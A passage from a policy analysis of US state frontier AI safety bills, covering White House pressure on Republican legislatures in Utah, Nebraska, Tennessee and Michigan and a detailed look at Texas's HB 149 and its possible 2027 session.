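Combining frontier AI safety and child safety in one bill also made the frontier provisions easy to remove. When the White House objected to the bills in Nebraska and Tennessee, legislators could delete those provisions, keep the ones about children and still say they had acted on AI. They could not have narrowed a bill about catastrophic risk alone in this way, though such a bill might never have got as far.

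### How federal pressure worked

The administration argues that developers sell the same models nationwide, so fifty sets of state rules would slow them down while the United States competes with China. This argument is stronger against some state laws than others. A company that already complied with California's law would have had to do fairly little more to comply with the frontier half of Utah's. The child-protection half was newer, and so more likely to add to the differences between state rules, yet in Tennessee the White House was prepared to accept that half.

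A more plausible reason for opposing the frontier half of Utah's bill is the effect a Republican law would have had on the debate in Congress. Axios pointed out that the bill echoed California's, and together they could have set a de facto national standard just as Congress was preparing for another fight over preemption.

The pressure needed to sway only a few people. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Bloomberg Government that the people who get intimidated are those at a "choke point", such as a governor or a speaker (*AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, 2026). A floor leader can stop a bill that most members would support if he or she doesn't schedule a vote.

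The clearest threat to these bills is the loss of federal money. In Missouri, a bill from Republican Senator Joe Nicola would make the owners and operators of AI systems responsible for harm those systems cause, though it is not a frontier safety bill. *White House Pressures Lawmakers in Missouri, Tennessee on AI Safeguard Bills* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that two fellow Republicans held it up because they feared the state would lose nearly $90 million in federal broadband money under the executive order. Nicola answered that Texas had passed an AI law and lost nothing, but he was working on an eleventh draft to meet the White House's concerns. No one has reported a similar threat in Utah, Nebraska or Tennessee, but the same order could worry legislators there.

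A source familiar with the contacts in Nebraska and Tennessee described them to Axios more mildly, as part of broader conversations between the administration and state officials about the president's priorities. The administration was asking Republicans to give up bills that other Republicans had written, and some resented it. One legislator complained to Axios about "unelected bureaucrats weighing in on issues they shouldn't be."

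### Why none of them passed

Bills fail so often that these four failures need no special explanation. In states that Trump won in 2024, including these four, about 30 per cent of AI bills passed in 2025, by the Consumer Federation of America's count. If each of the four bills had had that chance of passing, all four would have failed about one time in four (0.7⁴ = 0.24). The lack of a Republican law is therefore weak evidence on its own, and what happened to each bill matters more.

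| Bill | Objections from state Republicans | Federal pressure | Ordinary reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 286 | Leaders opposed state rules on AI development | Calls and a memo | The House circled it before the memo, and the session was short |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | None reported | Calls to legislators | A rival chatbot bill passed first |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | None reported before the White House called | A call that led to the amendment | Stuck in a Senate committee as the session ended |
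| Michigan HB 4668 | None reported | None reported | No law more than a year after a committee cleared it |

Federal pressure is the best-supported cause in Tennessee, where the sponsor cited it and the frontier duties were removed within days. It probably mattered in Nebraska, though Axios's account relies partly on unnamed sources. The pressure was most public in Utah, but there it is harder to separate from the leaders' own doubts. Schultz may have used the White House's objection as a pretext for a decision he would have made anyway, or he may have adopted the objection because it came from the White House. Federal pressure explains the outcome in Michigan least well.

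Ordinary attrition seems to explain why the bills in Nebraska and Tennessee finally failed, but by then no frontier safety bill was left to pass. If the White House had stayed out, Tennessee's House would probably have voted on the frontier version, and the committee votes suggest it would have passed. It is much less certain that the Senate would have agreed, since it let even the weaker bill die.

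General Republican hostility to regulation doesn't account well for bills that Republicans wrote and approved unanimously in committee. Republican control mattered in 2026 largely because it gave a president who opposed the bills allies who could stop them. Illinois's Democratic leaders had no reason to take such a call seriously, and Governor Pritzker could criticise the president at the signing. If this is right, the effect of party depends on who is in the White House, and Republican legislatures might be quite willing to pass these bills under a president who supported them.

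Fiefia will be in the Utah Senate for the 2027 session and has said he expects the debate to continue there, perhaps with a stronger bill. Congress may limit what that bill can do. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from setting their own risk transparency, audit and incident reporting requirements for developers, but would keep state rules that protect minors. As introduced, it would let Utah pass only the child-protection half of HB 286, though according to a summary Trahan published in November, more protective state laws would stand.

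## Texas: an AI industry, a Republican government and a different kind of AI law

Texas is the large Republican-governed state closest to having an AI industry of its own, so it should be the best place to tell the effect of party from the effect of industry. It has not had a frontier safety bill, though it should have by now if a home industry produces such bills whichever party governs. Texas did pass a broad AI law in 2025, and its Republicans have been regulating technology companies from other states since 2021.

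### What Texas has, and since when

Tesla moved its headquarters from Palo Alto to Austin in December 2021. It trains its driving software on a large computing cluster at its Austin factory but doesn't develop the general-purpose models that frontier laws cover. Abilene, in west Texas, has the first site of Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI announced with Oracle and SoftBank in January 2025. OpenAI is still based in San Francisco, so neither company gives Texas the headquarters of a frontier developer.

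Only xAI could do that, because its parent, SpaceX, is now based in Texas. Elon Musk announced SpaceX's move from California in July 2024, but SpaceX did not buy xAI until February 2026. (xAI had already merged with the social network X, which had moved to Bastrop, near Austin, but xAI kept its own head office in Palo Alto.)

These dates make Texas a poor test. The legislature's last regular session ended on June 2, 2025, eight months before SpaceX bought xAI, and the next begins on January 12, 2027. By then Republicans will no longer have unified control, because Democrats won the governorship and the state House in November 2026. Texas will therefore have held no regular session in this period with both a frontier lab and a Republican government. The lack of a frontier bill in 2026 isn't evidence either way, because the legislature wasn't meeting.

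The 2025 session can still test the broader industry explanation, in which jobs, investment and data centres count as well as headquarters. Texas already had the second-largest share of the country's AI job postings, well ahead of New York.

### Capriglione's first bill

Texas also had a legislator who wanted to regulate AI, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, near Fort Worth. He chaired the House's Innovation and Technology Caucus and had written the state's 2023 data privacy law. In October 2024 he published a draft AI bill after months of work and, he said, input from more than 300 industry experts and others. Pluribus News' *Texas lawmaker unveils sweeping AI bill for 2025* suggested the bill could become a blueprint for Republican states.

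He filed it as HB 1709 in December. Texas Scorecard's *Texas lawmaker proposes measure to regulate artificial intelligence development* reports his statement that the bill would keep Texas a hub for responsible technology. Governor Newsom later made a similar claim about SB 53 in California.

But Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* dealt with a different subject, "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help decide such things as who gets a job, a loan or a home. The first term it defined was "algorithmic discrimination". A developer whose system posed a risk of discrimination, deceptive manipulation or unlawful use of personal data would have had to investigate and tell the state attorney general. A company that used a high-risk system would have had to assess its effects every year, and again within 90 days of any "intentional and substantial modification".

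Fortune (2025) noted that the Texas bill, unlike SB 1047, did not apply only to developers of the largest models. It also quoted a complaint that developers modify frontier language models enough to require a new assessment almost every month. A bank using such a model to screen loan applications could have had to assess it almost continuously.

The law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act*, compares the first version of the act with Colorado's AI law and the European Union's AI Act. Capriglione had been following the model of a multistate working group, in which legislators from both parties were drafting similar bills on high-risk systems. So policy diffusion had reached Texas, but the idea came from Colorado rather than California. That isn't surprising, because in the autumn of 2024 Colorado had a signed law and California's SB 1047 had just been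 vetoed.

Technology companies and free-market groups objected to HB 1709. In March 2025 Capriglione replaced it with HB 149, which dropped the high-risk category and the associated assessments. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Pluribus News that the new bill was more balanced and "consistent with Texas values and the Trump administration's approach". He thought the break with the working group signalled a new direction for Republican-led states. Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University was less impressed and called it "a far more minimalist approach to AI safety and AI regulation".

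It isn't clear who was responsible for the retreat. Davis Polk says legislators cut the bill back after President Trump's January 2025 executive order, which called for removing burdensome rules on AI developers. But companies and free-market groups were already complaining when the order came, and both pressures favored a weaker bill.

### What HB 149 does

HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed the House 146 to 3 on April 23, 2025. The Senate amended it and passed it 31 to 0 a month later. The House accepted the Senate's changes 121 to 17 on May 30, and Governor Greg Abbott signed the bill on June 22. LegiScan lists eight Republican sponsors and four Democratic ones.

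Besides the high-risk category, the bill also lost a limit on using AI to restrict people's access to political content. The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) still described that limit, but the final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), does not include it. The table lists the final text's main prohibitions.

| Prohibited conduct | Who must comply | Intent required |
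|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Developers and users of AI systems | The system must intentionally aim at this |
| Infringing rights under the US Constitution | Developers and users of AI systems | This must be the sole intent |
| Discriminating unlawfully against a protected group | Developers and users of AI systems, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate; unequal results alone are not enough |
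| Producing child abuse images or illegal sexual deepfakes | Developers and distributors | This must be the sole intent |
| Sexual text chat that imitates a child | Developers and distributors | They must act intentionally |
| Giving people a "social score" that leads to unfair treatment | Government bodies | Intent to assign a score |
| Identifying people from biometric data without consent, where this infringes their rights | Government bodies | None stated |

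Government agencies must also tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers must tell people when they use one in treatment. The act stops Texas cities from making their own rules on AI.

The intent requirements make most of these prohibitions hard to break. Few companies build products solely to violate the Constitution, and a lender does not break the act if its software unintentionally rejects a disproportionate share of Black applicants.

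The investigative powers are much broader. After a single consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose and training data, the metrics its developer uses to evaluate it, its known limitations and the safeguards applied after release. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, stress that the attorney general needs no prior evidence of wrongdoing. In their example, one Texan's unsworn, unverified complaint that a chatbot is censoring speech could lead the attorney general to demand documents from both the Texas company that offers the chatbot and the out-of-state company that built the model.

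Punishing a company is harder, because it has 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, and a court must presume that it took reasonable care unless the state shows otherwise. The company can also defend itself by showing that somebody else misused the system, or that it found the problem through its own testing. Fines run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that can be fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't, with up to $40,000 for each day a violation continues. At the maximum rate, the daily fines would reach $1 million after 25 days, which is as much as California can charge for a single violation of SB 53. Ferraro and Saber nonetheless expect the state to review many companies and punish few.

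The act also sets up a "sandbox", in which approved companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months while the state waives some of its other laws. The companies must file quarterly reports, and the act's own prohibitions still apply. A seven-member advisory council studies AI and makes recommendations, but it can't issue binding rules.

The act imposes no frontier-model duties. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, no definition of catastrophic risk and no whistleblower protections, and it doesn't require safety plans, incident reports or audits. Ferraro and Saber describe it as a law about uses of AI and "not the power of the models themselves".

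Suppose a terrorist gets a general-purpose chatbot to help make a biological weapon. In California, New York or Illinois, a large developer would already have had to publish a plan for dealing with that risk, and would have to report the incident. In Texas, the developer would have broken HB 149 only if it had intentionally built or deployed the chatbot to encourage crime, and it could cite the terrorist's misuse as a defense. The Texas attorney general also can't seek a fine over a system that nobody has deployed, so the state can't fine a lab over a model it uses only internally, which California's law tries to cover.

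The Texas law overlaps most with frontier laws in the information the attorney general can demand, because frontier laws also make developers describe their evaluation results and safeguards. But in Texas, developers send this information to the attorney general after a complaint and don't have to make it public.

### The state that passed the most AI measures

Texas skipped frontier safety even though its legislature was active on AI. In *How different states are approaching AI*, Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025) counted 260 AI measures that state legislators had introduced that year by June 27, of which 22 had passed. Texas had passed more than any other state, although New York had introduced the most.

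The timing of the Brookings count favored Texas, because the state's session was over and Abbott had just finished signing bills, while California's legislature had more than two months to go and Governor Hochul had not yet acted on RAISE. Only 22 measures had passed nationwide, so two or three of them may account for Texas's lead. The ranking also depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill. The Consumer Federation of America, counting about six weeks later, found ten times as many AI laws, and most of that difference must come from the definitions.

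Dawson and colleagues also note that Texas failed to pass a high percentage of its AI bills. They present this as typical of the lighter approach in Republican-led states, and say bills with strict duties for developers came mostly from Democrats in states such as California, New York and New Jersey. HB 1709 was an exception, but Capriglione withdrew it.

Babwah Brennen found nearly two dozen other AI bills filed in the week of the March deadline alone, which suggests that Texas legislators had time for AI in 2025. Some of the bills worried conservatives more than companies. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Lawmakers Tackle AI* criticized the cost and growth of state authority in HB 149 and also in SB 1964 and HB 2818, the last two of which mainly concerned the government's own use of AI.

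### Texas laws for companies based elsewhere

Texas Republicans have repeatedly regulated Silicon Valley, so a belief that this is California's job does not explain the absence of a frontier bill in Texas.

HB 20, which Abbott signed in 2021, bars social media platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing posts because of the viewpoint they express. The platforms it mainly targeted were all based outside Texas at the time. The law also makes platforms publish their content rules and issue a transparency report twice a year. In form, it is quite close to a frontier safety law, which also makes the largest companies publish a policy and report on how they apply it. Trade groups sued, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

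SB 2420, signed in May 2025, requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. The two main app stores belong to Apple and Google, both Californian companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, phoned Abbott to ask for changes or a veto. Abbott signed the bill, but a federal judge blocked the law that December, shortly before it was due to take effect.

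HB 149 applies to anyone who does business in Texas or makes a product that Texans use. Sherri Greenberg of the University of Texas at Austin told The Texas Tribune that the attorney general could enforce the rules wherever an AI system was based.

Texas Republicans were therefore willing to regulate large technology companies from other states, even when one of the country's most powerful executives personally objected. But HB 20 answered a Republican complaint about censorship, and SB 2420 was about children. In 2025 Texas Republicans had not taken up the risk of an AI catastrophe as a cause, and nobody had yet tried pairing it with child safety, as Republicans in other states did a year later.

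### Why nobody filed a frontier bill

The legislature's odd-year calendar helps explain why no Texas Republican had filed a full frontier safety bill. Texas legislators had to file ordinary bills by March 14, 2025. By then legislators in only four states (California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts) had filed a full frontier safety bill, and all the lead sponsors were Democrats. A Republican first filed one that June, in Michigan, and other Republicans followed in 2026, when Texas had no session. A Texas Republican who met the March deadline would therefore have been the first Republican in the country to file one.

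Like Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd years, and none of the four has had a full bill. This is only weak evidence that the legislative calendar matters, because if eight states with bills were chosen at random from the fifty, none of these four would be among them about half the time.

The calendar can't fully explain this, because the Democrats who did file had the same few months. There were 62 Democrats in the Texas House in 2025, and any of them could have copied SB 1047 in a week, as legislators in Massachusetts more or less did. None is known to have tried. Republican control may have discouraged them, since a minority member's bill on an obscure subject had little chance of passing, though plenty of legislators file such bills anyway. It seems more likely that nobody had brought them the idea. Encode and the Secure AI Project, which later worked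 on the Republican bills elsewhere, are not known to have been active in Austin during that session. The one legislator who had spent months on AI was working from Colorado's model.

Texas had no frontier lab in 2025, but this is a poor explanation for its lack of a frontier bill, because New York and Illinois had bills without having labs. Texas is still consistent with the narrow industry explanation, that bills begin in states with labs, since that gave no reason to expect a bill there. It fits less well with the broader explanation, that bills begin where the AI industry is large, because Texas had more AI job openings than New York but no frontier bill.

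Industry resistance is harder to judge because Texas, unlike California, had no frontier bill for a lab to oppose. The replacement of HB 1709 shows that Texas legislators would listen to objections to AI regulation, and it may have discouraged other legislators. But it came in March, shortly before the filing deadline. Some of the resistance also had little to do with protecting Texas companies. Texas Policy Research's *Texas AI Regulation and the Case for Federal Preemption* opposed HB 149 even after its revisions, arguing that it would expand the bureaucracy, and called for a single federal framework.

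Texas legislators appear willing to stand up to the AI industry. In November 2026 Joan Huffman, a Republican state senator, filed SB 293 to repeal tax breaks for data centres, and 23 of the 31 senators signed on, according to the Democratic newsletter *Democrats Are Filing Bills Like A Majority Party* (Davis, 2026). Repealing a subsidy is different from imposing a safety rule, but legislators afraid of losing AI investment would be unlikely to support the repeal.

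The remaining explanation is party. Some Texas Republicans do oppose new duties for AI developers. At a festival in September 2026, US Representative Jodey Arrington argued for "erring on the side of innovation" to beat China (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*). The case for regulation came partly from a businessman, Chris Hyams, the former head of the job site Indeed. Abbott was cautious about federal policy even when he signed the much milder HB 149. In his signing message, he told agencies to protect the state's federal funding if Congress passed its proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He did this six months before the executive order that threatened states' broadband money, so a Republican governor could weigh the risk without being prompted by the White House.

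Party may well explain why HB 149 is so mild, but it isn't needed to explain why Texas had no frontier bill in 2025. Most states have had none, whichever party governs them. The legislative calendar and the lack of anyone who wanted such a bill seem to explain its absence fairly well.

### The 2027 session

Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott to become the first Democrat elected governor of Texas since 1990, according to Scripps News' *Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeats Greg Abbott in historic Texas governor upset* (2026). Republicans also lost every other statewide race, and Klibanoff (2026), in *Democrats seize power in Texas, ending decades of GOP dominance*, called the result the end of decades of Republican dominance. In 2027, Democrats will run the House while Republicans keep the Senate, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*. The state will then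 have both xAI's parent company and a divided government, a combination on which the simple party and industry explanations have never been tested.

By Davis's count, legislators filed 1,262 bills on November 9, the first day they could. Only one AI bill has received much attention, HB 914 from Suleman Lalani, a Democrat. 600 ESPN El Paso's *Texas Wants Businesses to Tell You When You're Talking to AI* explains that it would extend HB 149's disclosure rule for government agencies to businesses, so that customers would know when they were talking to a machine. HB 914 is a consumer protection bill. There had been no reports of a frontier safety bill by early December.

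It is too early to conclude much from that. Filing stays open for the session's first 60 days, until March 12, and most newly elected members can't file until they take office in January. HB 149 appeared only around the 2025 deadline. A bill would also need a new sponsor, because Capriglione did not run for re-election.

| What could happen in Texas in 2027 | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Nobody files a full frontier bill by March 12 | A lab's parent company in the state is not enough to produce a bill, even when Democrats run one chamber |
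| The House passes a bill and the Senate lets it die | Republican control of a single chamber may be enough to stop these laws, though many bills die in the second chamber anyway |
| Both chambers pass a bill and Hinojosa signs it | A state can pass such a law without unified Democratic control |
| Legislators weaken a bill after SpaceX or xAI objects | A home lab can make a law milder outside California too |

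The third outcome would be the most informative, because all three existing laws came from states that Democrats fully controlled. But Texas will gain a Democratic governor and a Democratic House less than a year after it gained a lab's parent company, so either change could explain a bill in 2027. If a Republican senator filed it, the change in party control would be a less likely explanation. If a new House Democrat filed a copy of Illinois's law, advocates and shared text might be a better explanation than xAI.

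The White House would also have fewer allies in Texas than it had in Utah or Tennessee. The lieutenant governor presides over the Texas Senate and, under its current rules, appoints its committees and sends bills to them. Vikki Goodwin, a Democrat, will take that office, although the Republican majority can change the rules when the session opens.

It is hard to guess whether xAI would oppose a bill. Most companies in its position would, but in August 2024 Musk said that California should probably pass SB 1047.
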